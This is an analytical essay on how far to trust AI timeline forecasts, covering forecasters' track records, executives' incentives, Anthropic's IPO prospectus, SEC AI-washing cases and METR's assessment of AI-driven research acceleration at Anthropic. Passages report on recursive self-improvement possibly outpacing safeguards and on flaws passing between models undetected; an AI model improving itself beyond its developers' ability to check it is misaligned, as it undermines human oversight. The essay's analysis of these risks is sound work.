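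Another of Amodei's forecasts can soon be checked. In January 2026 he said at Davos that the industry might be six to twelve months away from AI doing most or all of software engineering from start to finish. That period ends in January 2027, and the forecast will be easier to judge if people agree before then on what counts as "most".

### Failures of capability and failures of adoption

In 2016, Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should therefore stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger graded him on radiologist jobs. The number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and there was still a shortage.

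That is strong evidence against his advice, but it hardly tests his claim about ability. A hospital could have software that reads scans better than its radiologists and still keep them because they do other work, patients want a doctor to take responsibility, or cheaper scans lead to more scans. Testing the claim would require comparing how software and radiologists performed on the same images in 2021.

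Altman's forecast about agents has a similar problem. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that agents advertised as personal assistants in 2025 struggled to attract users. Coding agents did far better, and by September Claude Code's annualized revenue was more than $500 million. Altman was close to right about programming if joining the workforce means that companies give agents work they would otherwise have given to employees, but he was wrong if it means that agents work alongside people in most offices.

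If a prediction failed because people were slow to adopt AI, rather than because the models fell short, that is a good reason to expect transformative AI later, since that milestone depends on people putting AI to use. It's a weaker reason to expect automated AI research later, because a developer can use its own models as soon as they work. Amodei's forecast shows both kinds of failure. Anthropic had every reason to use Claude wherever it could, so its own shortfall in October 2025 was probably due to the limits of what Claude could do. The rest of the industry could buy much the same models but was further behind, which looks more like slow adoption.

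### Hassabis's moving date

None of the dates Demis Hassabis has given for AGI has arrived yet, but he has changed them often enough to be worth tracking. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists three estimates. In December 2025 he said AGI could be five to ten years away, in May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or possibly sooner, and in October 2026 he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine.

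澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) adds two intermediate estimates from Demis Hassabis, who defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, and in June he gave three to five years, give or take a year. Over ten months, the middle of his range moved roughly four years earlier, from about mid-2033 to about spring 2029.

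A forecaster who has taken in all the evidence shouldn't be able to predict which way she will revise next. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on Saturday but already knows that she will say 60% on Thursday, she should say 60% today. The same reasoning applies to Hassabis, whose expected wait for AGI has shrunk since December from about seven and a half years to two and a half. If he expected the wait to keep shrinking at that rate and reach zero in about March 2027, he should already be predicting AGI for that date.

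A long run of revisions in the same direction suggests that a forecaster reacts too slowly to news, and that listeners should shift their estimates further in that direction than he has. Hassabis has made only about two clear revisions, since his estimates from April, May and June are so similar, and two revisions would go in the same direction half the time by chance.

The run also depends on which estimate one starts from. At another point in 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*, Hassabis said that AI able to come up with something like relativity, which he offered as a benchmark for AGI, was "probably like 3-5 years away". Starting from that estimate, his timeline moved later and then earlier. He still uses Einstein as a test. In the version described in Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026), an AI would have to reach Einstein's 1905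 discoveries using only what people knew by 1901.

Still, something must have changed Hassabis's view this year. Tom's Guide attributes the change partly to progress in AI agents, though he has also said that he chose some of his urgent language to get the attention of governments and the public. He also no longer runs Google DeepMind day to day, having become Alphabet's chief scientist and the lab's chair in August.

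The AI Futures Project's dates have moved in both directions. In April 2025, the group's rough median for a superhuman coder was 2028. Its timelines lengthened over the rest of that year, and Lifland's preferred settings for its model put a SAR in March 2032. By November 2026, its central dates for a SAR had moved earlier, to 2027 and 2028. These reversals suggest that the group doesn't always react too slowly, but a swing of four or five years within about a year means any single date deserves little weight.

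### How outside forecasters did

Developers' misses would look worse if outsiders had been consistently right. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people forecast the coming year's AI progress in a survey from the AI Digest. They were mostly junior AI professionals, and half of them expected machines to beat human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compared their median answers with the results:

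| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | **$30.4 billion** |
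| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasters predicted benchmark results well on average, but they underestimated revenue by nearly half. Few groups were more bullish, so their record counts against the view that enthusiasts always exaggerate.

The survey also asked for the probability that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in each of several areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for model autonomy. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The Brier scores are 0.16, 0.49 and 0.12. They average 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% each time, mainly because of the weapons forecast. Epoch AI mentions a separate study in which biology experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, also drastically underestimated how much AI would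 help in this area.

The most useful finding for timelines is that people who expected human-level machines by 2030 did about as well as people who expected them later, with a small difference in favour of the later group that wasn't statistically significant. To explain this, Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize. Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores but predict dates for AGI that are decades apart, because they disagree about how much those scores mean. A good record over one year is therefore only weak evidence that someone's date for AGI is right.

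The AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. It later graded the scenario's predictions for that year by comparing the actual pace of progress with the predicted pace, rather than by counting how many came true. Progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted, and most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of the year was 74.5%, against a prediction of 85%.

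The pace of progress can be used to adjust a forecast's dates. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing both numbers by the pace, 0.65, gives 32 and 51 months, which puts the same events between late 2027 and mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

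The 65% depends on the group's own choices. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. Progress on METR's time horizon was at 104% of the pace in the trajectory the group had meant to publish, but only 66% of the pace in the one it published, which contained an error. One of the graders later explained in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts that the grade for how much AI speeds up research was low mostly because the group had lowered its estimate of the starting point. The grader added that revenue had since moved further ahead of the scenario. People who grade their own predictions can be lenient, but the group published a spreadsheet of every prediction and result, so others can check the grades. None of the company leaders in the earlier table has done anything similar.

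### What one hit in five is worth

One of the Ledger's five settled forecasts came true, a hit rate of 20%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be very different. A common way to allow for this is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every hit rate between 0% and 100% as equally plausible before any results come in. The expected hit rate after the results is then

(hits + 1) ÷ (forecasts + 2) = (1 + 1) ÷ (5 + 2) ≈ 29%

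The 95% interval for the hit rate runs from 4% to 64%, which is consistent with forecasters who are almost always wrong or who are right more often than not. The record also combines five people who have little in common. The three who lead AI developers, Amodei, Musk and Altman, have no hits in three predictions, which gives an expected hit rate of 20% and an interval from about 1% to 60%.

Even these wide intervals are valid only if the five forecasts are a fair sample, and they aren't. The Ledger logs what it calls "the loudest public predictions about AI", and loud predictions tend to be bold. Suppose a company's executives make twenty forecasts in a year. Fifteen are modest, such as that the next model will beat the last one on some benchmark, and twelve of those come true. The other five are bold, and one comes true. The executives were right 65% of the time, but a list of only their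 five bold forecasts would show 20%.

The record of bold claims may be the right one for judging another bold claim, but it doesn't show that the executives are usually wrong about everything. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions is less useful even for judging bold claims, because it leaves out successful forecasts by design, and nobody can calculate a hit rate from failures alone. Its many failures include Simon's 1965 promise that machines would do any human work within twenty years and Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that they would reach average human intelligence in three to eight.

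For anyone who thinks AGI hasn't arrived, every AGI forecast that has come due was wrong, and forecasts of 2030 or 2040 can't be checked yet. This would be true whether AGI were a year away or a century away, so the many failed forecasts since the 1960s don't show which is the case. For the same reason, sceptics who said "not yet" have been right every time, and they will be until AGI arrives.

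## Allowing for the speaker's interests

When an estate agent says a flat is ten minutes from the station, most people add five minutes without thinking the agent is a liar. Listeners can make the same allowance for an executive who says AGI is two years away, but it's harder to get right. The agent only wants to sell the flat, whereas investors, recruits, customers, regulators and rivals all hear the executive at once, and an early date pleases some and alarms others.

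### Interests that bring the date forward

Investors have the most money at stake. Anthropic spent autumn 2026 preparing to sell shares to the public at a price that would value it at up to $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Its revenue over the previous nine months was $33.2 billion. Investors who pay that much are paying for what they expect AI to do later, and they should pay more if they expect it sooner.

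AI developers also have an interest in impressing customers. At re:Invent 2026, a conference held by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, Altman predicted that OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe (Rediff, 2026). He also said that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027. At the same event, OpenAI and Amazon announced that Amazon's customers could use OpenAI's latest cybersecurity model, with up to $25 million in credits for those who qualified. A business choosing a supplier for several years wants the one whose next model will be best, so Altman had a reason to make these predictions whether or not the next model was exceptional.

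The evidence about recruits is weaker. In a June 2025 memo to Meta's staff, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and introduced researchers he had just hired from rival developers. A researcher is more likely to change jobs to help build superintelligence than to improve advertisements. Zuckerberg probably thought of recruits when he wrote the memo, but it doesn't prove that he chose his words for them.

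Unusually, Hassabis has admitted to an interest, saying that he meant some of his urgent language to rouse governments and the public. Tom's Guide paraphrases him and doesn't specify which remarks he had in mind, so readers can't adjust his forecast of two to three years to allow for this. The admission doesn't make the forecast false. But someone trying to rouse a government has a good reason to name the earliest date he finds plausible, because a government that prepares too late may not get another chance, whereas preparing too early wastes some money, so it's worth asking such a speaker for his median estimate.

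Amodei gave a similar account of himself in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), saying that as AI systems became more powerful, he wanted to make his points "more forcefully, more publicly". That year he also campaigned against a ten-year moratorium on AI regulation and for controls on chip exports to China. Both causes look more urgent if powerful AI is near. He says his belief came before his politics, but his opponents suspect the reverse. He would sound equally forceful in either case, so his forcefulness is poor evidence of when powerful AI will arrive.

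### Reasons to name a later date, or none

Other interests give developers reason to say less. In its IPO prospectus, the document a company must publish before it first sells shares to the public, Anthropic warned that the damages from a "catastrophic AI-related incident" could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. A company facing that risk has to consider how its statements would sound in court. If its chief executive had announced that next year's model could design a weapon, its lawyers would struggle to argue later that nobody foresaw the harm. Executives who keep quiet for this reason don't say so, which makes the legal risk much easier to document than its effect on what they say.

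Frank talk can also annoy a government. Anthropic told investors that its "public positions on AI regulation and safety" could bring political backlash and disproportionate regulation, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. The US Defense Department had already labelled the company a national security risk and barred it as a supplier, after Anthropic refused to lift restrictions on how the Pentagon could use its models. That dispute wasn't about forecasts, but it showed other developers how the government might respond if they clashed with it.

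A company's own safety rules can give it a reason to underrate its models. OpenAI promises stronger safeguards when a model crosses certain thresholds, and those safeguards take time and money. On 17 November OpenAI nevertheless rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released outside the company with that rating, according to The Random Archivist, in *2027*. That is an anonymous blog, but readers can check the claim against OpenAI's public system card, the safety report published with the model. The rating deserves more weight than Altman's remarks at re:Invent, because OpenAI had to act on it.

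A company has less to gain by pretending that it hasn't crossed a threshold if crossing it no longer forces the company to stop. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy, which Fortune (2026) said left the company "significantly less constrained by its own rules than before". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that Anthropic wouldn't help anyone by stopping training models while its competitors pressed ahead.

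A developer that keeps secrets from rivals can still boast about a result while hiding how it got there. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing the "competitive landscape" as one reason. Outsiders therefore lack the information they would need to check a developer's predicted date, though this secrecy doesn't bias the date in either direction.

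Securities law also restricts what a company may say while it prepares to sell shares. Anthropic announced its confidential draft filing in a notice of a few sentences under Rule 135, which limits such notices to basic facts about the offering. The notice mentions neither Claude nor AGI. Although the company said little about the share sale, it still spoke publicly about the technology, and within days it published *When AI builds itself*, a long warning about recursive self-improvement.

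### How much a biased speaker can convey

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 paper *Strategic Information Transmission* set out economists' standard model of what a listener can learn from a speaker with different interests. The model deals with cheap talk, meaning statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that nobody can check at the time.

Let the nearness of AGI be a number *x* between 0 (remote) and 1 (imminent), with every value equally likely beforehand. The speaker knows *x* and the listener doesn't. The speaker says something, and the listener then forms an estimate, *y*. The listener wants the estimate to be accurate, while the speaker wants it to be too high by a fixed amount *b*:

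listener's loss = (y − x)²

speaker's loss = (y − x − b)²

With *b* = 0.1, a speaker who knows that the truth is 0.5 would like the listener to believe 0.6. He would dislike a belief of 0.7 as much as a belief of 0.5, so he wants to exaggerate only by a limited amount.

If the speaker announced the number and listeners took him at his word, he would say 0.6 when the truth was 0.5. Listeners who know his bias would then subtract 0.1, so he would say 0.7, and they would subtract 0.2. The exaggeration and the correction would keep growing, so no exact number can be believed.

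Vague words can work where exact numbers fail. Let the speaker say "far" when nearness is below some boundary *a*, and "soon" when it is above. A listener who hears "far" guesses the middle of the lower range, *a*/2, and one who hears "soon" guesses the middle of the upper range, (1 + *a*)/2. The arrangement holds only if a speaker exactly at the boundary doesn't care which word he uses. The belief he would like to produce, *a* + *b*, must therefore lie halfway between the two guesses:

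a + b = (1 + 2a)/4, so a = ½ − 2b

With *b* = 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the listener guesses either 0.15 or 0.65. A speaker at the boundary would like the listener to believe 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both guesses. The speaker says "soon" in 70% of cases.

A third word would not work. The same reasoning applies at every boundary, so each range must be wider than the one below it by 4*b*, which is 0.4 here. Even if the lowest range had almost no width, the next two would need widths of at least 0.4 and 0.8, which add up to more than the total of 1. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the boundary between "far" and "soon" falls to zero, so the speaker always says "soon" and conveys nothing.

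| Speaker's bias (b) | Most messages that can survive | Share of cases in which he uses the "soonest" message | Reduction in the listener's expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 53% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 70% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 90% | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% | **None** |

A moderately biased speaker is still informative, but mostly when he says "far". Suppose AGI counts as very near if *x* is above 0.7, which has a 30% chance beforehand. With *b* = 0.1, the speaker says "soon" in all of those cases and in four-sevenths of the others. Hearing "soon" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.75, which raises the chance from 30% to about 43%. If he says "far", the chance falls to zero. A forecast should therefore change more when someone with every reason to promise AGI next year says it is ten years away than when someone makes another promise of next year.

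At every level of bias, a worse outcome can also sustain itself. If listeners ignore everything executives say, executives have no reason to choose their words carefully, so the listeners are right to ignore them.

The model assumes that the speaker talks only once, so he has no reputation to protect. Real executives speak repeatedly, and listeners who track their predictions can punish exaggeration, though Musk has kept predicting superintelligence for "next year" with little sign of losing his audience. The model also assumes that no one can check the speaker's claim later. Amodei's claim about AI-written code was cheap talk when he made it in March 2025, but within months outsiders could compare it with what Anthropic's engineers were doing.

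It also has only one speaker. Agreement between two speakers with opposite interests can be very informative, but agreement among five developers who all gain from an early date is much less informative, and a listener shouldn't count it as five separate pieces of evidence.

A less obvious assumption is that the speaker knows the truth and the listener knows the speaker's bias. No executive knows when AGI will arrive, and nobody can look up Altman's bias, *b*, though a speaker's past predictions give a rough idea of it. If events have usually taken three times as long as a speaker predicted, listeners can adjust the next prediction by about that much, whether the errors came from self-interest or honest optimism.

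### The case for hearing marketing

Gary Marcus and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, are among the best-known people who see marketing in these statements. Their argument can hold even if nobody is lying, because people who believe that AGI is near are more likely to found AI companies, and investors are more likely to fund those who believe it most. These sincere optimists then spend their days with people who share their view.

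In *Is AI progress slowing down?* (2024), Narayanan, Kapoor and Benedikt Ströbl pointed out that Ilya Sutskever's view had changed along with his interests. Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, championed ever-larger models while OpenAI was raising money to train them. He later started a company with far less money than its rivals, and began to talk about the limits of that approach. He may have changed his mind because of something he learned in between. Still, if insiders' views change with their funding, their access to unreleased models is a weaker reason to trust those views than it seems.

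In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that the economic effects of AI will take decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly. If so, the timing of those effects depends on how fast organisations such as hospitals and insurers change. Insiders know no more about that than anyone else, although they see early what a model can do. As with the software for radiologists, slow adoption matters more for transformative AI than for automated research.

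Marcus extends the suspicion to Anthropic's financial projections. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi quotes him as seeing no "chance in hell" that the company will meet them. Zvi considers the projections modest and offers to bet on them if a sceptic will give him odds that match that confidence.

On this reading, even AI developers' warnings are advertisements. A carmaker that publicly warns that its new model is too fast for ordinary drivers is also telling everyone that the car is fast.

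The usual reply is that some of these people said the same things before they had anything to sell. Shane Legg wrote on his blog in December 2009, the year before he co-founded DeepMind, that human-level AI was most likely to arrive around 2025, with an average estimate of 2028. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival, and that it was sloppy to assume it was very far off. He gave no date, and he already had commercial interests as the head of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, but neither he nor Legg can have been promoting a company he hadn't yet founded.

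That is good evidence that they were sincere but hardly any that they were right, since the marketing reading is compatible with sincere optimism. If Legg named 2028 in 2009 and still gives better than even odds for "minimal AGI" before that year, most of his forecast can't have come from what he has seen inside Google. Still, what he saw there could have changed his mind and didn't, which is some evidence for his forecast.

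Another reply is that marketing departments don't usually ask for regulation, or call for their industry to slow down, as Amodei did in September. Critics answer that rules can protect the leading companies, and Big Technology found people in Silicon Valley who think Amodei wants to shut out competitors. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that Altman ruled out listing OpenAI in 2026 as "ill-advised" amid concerns about AI safety. But share prices were volatile at the time, so he also had an ordinary reason to wait.

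Anthropic's prospectus is a better test. If talk of danger sold shares, it should feature prominently in the document written to sell them. Zvi found instead that Anthropic mentioned existential risk briefly, treated the problem of controlling its models as mostly prosaic and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. Anthropic evidently didn't think that fear of its product would attract shareholders. Marketing is therefore a poor explanation for the warnings, but a much better one for the prospectus's many promises of abundance.

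### What Anthropic told investors

Shareholders can sue over the contents of a prospectus, which gives the company a reason to be accurate in it. Under American law, a company is liable for material misstatements and misleading omissions in the registration statement for a share sale, the filing that contains the prospectus, even if nobody meant to deceive. Nisli (2026), in *Was the AI in the Code, or Just in the Valuation?*, explains that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would be substantially likely to consider it important.

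In the boldest sentence of its prospectus, Anthropic writes that it believes abundant AI will "rapidly" transform every sector of the economy "in ways greater than the impact of industrialization, electricity, semiconductors, and the internet", as KJZZ quotes it. That prediction goes further than transformative AI, but it is worded as an opinion. The US Supreme Court held in 2015, in a case about the pharmacy company Omnicare, that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, though a company can still be liable if it conceals facts that undermine the opinion. So the sentence is decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders hold this belief, but "rapidly" commits them to very little on timing.

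The prospectus also cites an estimate by the research firm IDC that AI's cumulative economic impact will be $22.5 trillion through 2031. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reported that Anthropic called this probably too low. Spread over five years, the estimate comes to $4.5 trillion a year, or less than 4% of last year's global output. Industrialisation had a larger effect than that, so IDC's estimate is far more modest than Anthropic's own stated belief.

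Anthropic was surprisingly direct about recursive self-improvement. Zvi reads achieving it, or "closing the loop", as the core of the company's business plan, and says Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals otherwise. The company also warned that its use of AI to speed up research may improve its models faster than it can develop safeguards for them, according to Arizona Daily Star's *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). Flaws could also pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

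The plan is better evidence than the list of dangers. Lawyers put a risk in a prospectus because leaving it out could get the company sued, and they would include this one whether they thought its probability was 2% or 60%. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. For the same reason, the warning that Anthropic's revenue won't "continue to grow at comparable rates" is weak evidence. Sales in the first half of 2026 were about fourteen times those of a year before, and no company can sustain that growth, with or without AGI.

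Unlike Amodei's interviews, the much-quoted passages of the prospectus use "rapidly" and "may" instead of years and percentages. Both he and Anthropic have put dates on "powerful AI" elsewhere, but the lack of dates here is very weak evidence that Anthropic privately doubts them. A careful lawyer would remove a date from a prospectus even if the whole board believed it, because failing to meet it would invite a lawsuit.

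### What Pichai told analysts

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, was less guarded. On the company's earnings call of 28 October he said, "I would expect the next twelve months to see continued acceleration because of RSI" (recursive self-improvement), according to Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). "Continued" implies that RSI had already begun to speed up Google's work.

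Pichai's statement on the call was, if anything, stronger than one Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had made two weeks earlier, though one might expect an executive to be more careful in front of financial analysts than elsewhere. According to The Random Archivist, Brin had said only that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill".

The law partly explains why Pichai could do this. Since 1995 listed companies have had a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, if they come with meaningful warnings that events may turn out differently. The safe harbour doesn't cover IPOs, so Pichai had a protection that Anthropic lacked. Alphabet reads out such a warning at the start of its calls. In its *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, it told listeners that its statements rested on "current expectations and assumptions" and that it had no obligation to update them.

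Pichai's written statement, issued with the same results, was more restrained. In the text in Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026), he discusses revenue and search queries and claims that Google's newest Gemini models, Argon and Carbon, lead the field, but he doesn't mention self-improvement.

He also didn't explain what would accelerate. It could be the abilities of Google's models, the pace of releases or the amount of code its engineers produce, and only the first would be strong evidence about AGI. The most concrete evidence concerns code. Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search* cites a report that teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search used Argon to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. That is a useful gain, and more convincing because errors fell as output rose, but it is much less than machines doing the research.

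So Pichai's remark is fairly good evidence that Google's management thinks AI is already speeding up its own development. It is weak evidence of how large the speedup is, and it contains no date for AGI.

### What American regulators punish

The legal risk depends on what kind of claim a company makes. In April 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, and the Department of Justice brought cases against Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate. He had told investors that AI completed 93% to 97% of purchases without human help. According to the SEC, contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere handled the vast majority of purchases, and engineers secretly processed orders by hand during demonstrations. Nisli notes that Saniger raised more than $42 million this way, and that the law he allegedly broke applies to both private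 and listed companies.

Lawyers call this "AI washing", and most of the cases have been just as crude. In 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 after the SEC found that they hadn't used AI as they claimed. The SEC brought no cases about AI claims in the first half of 2026 but three in August and September, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). One was against GenesisAI, a start-up whose customer waiting list allegedly didn't exist. The other two concerned supposed AI trading platforms. One of these platforms advertised its signals as 98% accurate, but the SEC alleged that it had never made a trade.

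Mondaq's *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later* (2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, started more than a dozen such cases last year, many over claims made to other businesses. Shareholders also sue, and AI-related securities class actions more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, according to figures cited in the American Bar Association's *AI Washing* (2026).

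In all the cases described here, regulators disputed claims about the present or the past, such as whether the software existed, worked or had been bought by anyone. They did not punish any executive in these cases for being wrong about when AGI would arrive. The threat of enforcement is therefore a reason to put more trust in Anthropic's figure for the share of its code that Claude writes, but hardly any reason to trust a date for "powerful AI".

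That seems unlikely to change soon. The SEC's enforcement director, David Woodcock, told Reuters on 30 October that he wanted accurate disclosures "so that investors know what they're getting into", according to the National Law Review's *SEC Again Puts Disclosures in Focus* (2026). In *SEC Warns AI Companies Over Misleading Disclosures* (2026), the law firm Gesmer Updegrove expects the next cases to concern AI financing, such as deals in which a supplier invests in its own customer. The firm adds that the SEC isn't responsible for deciding whether AI is a good investment, and that companies remain free to pursue ambitious strategies that may never make a profit.

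## Estimating what developers know and have not published

Anthropic's employees use models that nobody outside the company can try, and they can see whether their own research is speeding up. For years, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the employees' forecasts rested on that knowledge or on the optimism found in any ambitious company.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best test so far of insiders' claims. It supports their main claim, that AI is already speeding up AI research by a lot, but outsiders cannot check most of the reasons for that conclusion.

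### What stays inside a company

A developer's newest model is the most obvious thing outsiders don't know about. The release lag is the time between a model's first use inside a developer and its public release, and some models are never released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that appear in METR's assessment under codenames. Model 2 finished training in July 2026, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem likewise came from an internal model more capable than Astra.

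An outsider can make a rough estimate of how far ahead the internal models are:

hidden lead = rate of progress × release lag

The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising by about 15 points a year in August. With a release lag of four months, a developer's best internal model would be about 5 points ahead of the best public one. If the pace of internal progress has doubled, the lead would be about 10 points, or eight months of progress at the old rate. Outsiders have to guess both the lag and the internal pace, which the developer knows.

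Developers could also get more out of the same model than their customers do by running it with more computing power. The forecaster Peter Wildeford guesses that they use something like 10,000 times as much as ordinary users do.

Training results may matter more for timelines than any finished model, because they give clues about models that don't exist yet. A developer knows whether a new method reaches the same performance with half the computing power, and whether small trial runs suggest that a larger one will work. Researchers can also tell whether they are running out of ideas long before it shows up in benchmark scores.

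### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, or roughly half a year of work for one person. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it.

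Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's summary of what it could see at Anthropic. The material included benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and the efficiency of Anthropic's methods, headcount, staff surveys, code output and spending on AI agents. METR also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. It interviewed about 15 key staff on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic withheld relevant data in a few cases.

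METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR collected data, did some of the analysis and gave feedback. METR was therefore probably better placed to question Anthropic's reasoning than to catch an error in its raw numbers.

METR had already shown that it was willing to question Anthropic's reasoning. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and framing. Zvi adds that METR's team hadn't expected to find substantial acceleration at Anthropic this autumn. METR's change of mind after seeing the data is therefore more persuasive than the view of someone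 who had expected acceleration all along.

In exchange for access, METR gave Anthropic the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right, and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely.

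### How much faster the models are improving

METR's headline estimate is a doubling, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline.

The main unredacted number comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

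The interval allows for noise in the scores but not for every choice an analyst makes, such as which models to include and where the old trend begins. When METR varied those choices, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. The whole range implies some acceleration, but 1.1 would mean only about five extra weeks of progress in a year, which would be hard to notice.

The most awkward alternative includes models from all developers, which lowers the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, which would make the old trend too low and the acceleration look larger than it is. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case including them makes the comparison less reliable and 1.9 is the better figure. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is consistent with both explanations.

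Unreleased models also complicate the estimate. Zvi notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7, in the safety documentation for one of Anthropic's Haiku models, rose to 1.9 once METR included recent internal models. These models belong in the data because the question is what Anthropic can do, but an analyst has to treat old and new models alike. If progress is steady and models are released four months after training ends, someone who dates the old models by release and the newest by the end of training will find sixteen months of progress in the last year, which looks like an acceleration of 1.3 times. METR did identify one unreleased model from 2022, so the older data are not entirely public either. The earlier estimate of 1.7 suggests that inconsistent dating could explain only a small part of the result.

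Epoch AI faces a related problem when it tests for acceleration across the industry. A company that releases models more often can seem to progress faster even if its best model improves no faster. Epoch AI therefore prepares its data in four ways and checks whether its conclusions hold in each. One way is to draw a line between successive record-holders instead of treating each release as a jump.

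METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. Other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI, so the 80% figure is the hardest of the important numbers to check.

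It is also easy to misread, because "twice as fast as last year" and "twice as fast as without AI" are different claims, and people on both sides of the argument tend to switch between them. If the pace has gone from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would now be about 1.2, so AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in ideas, data or computing power that would stop further progress in the next twelve months. This may be the most important finding for timelines, but it is also one of the least certain. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it wasn't confident in its final conclusion.

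### Why twelve times as productive can mean twice as fast

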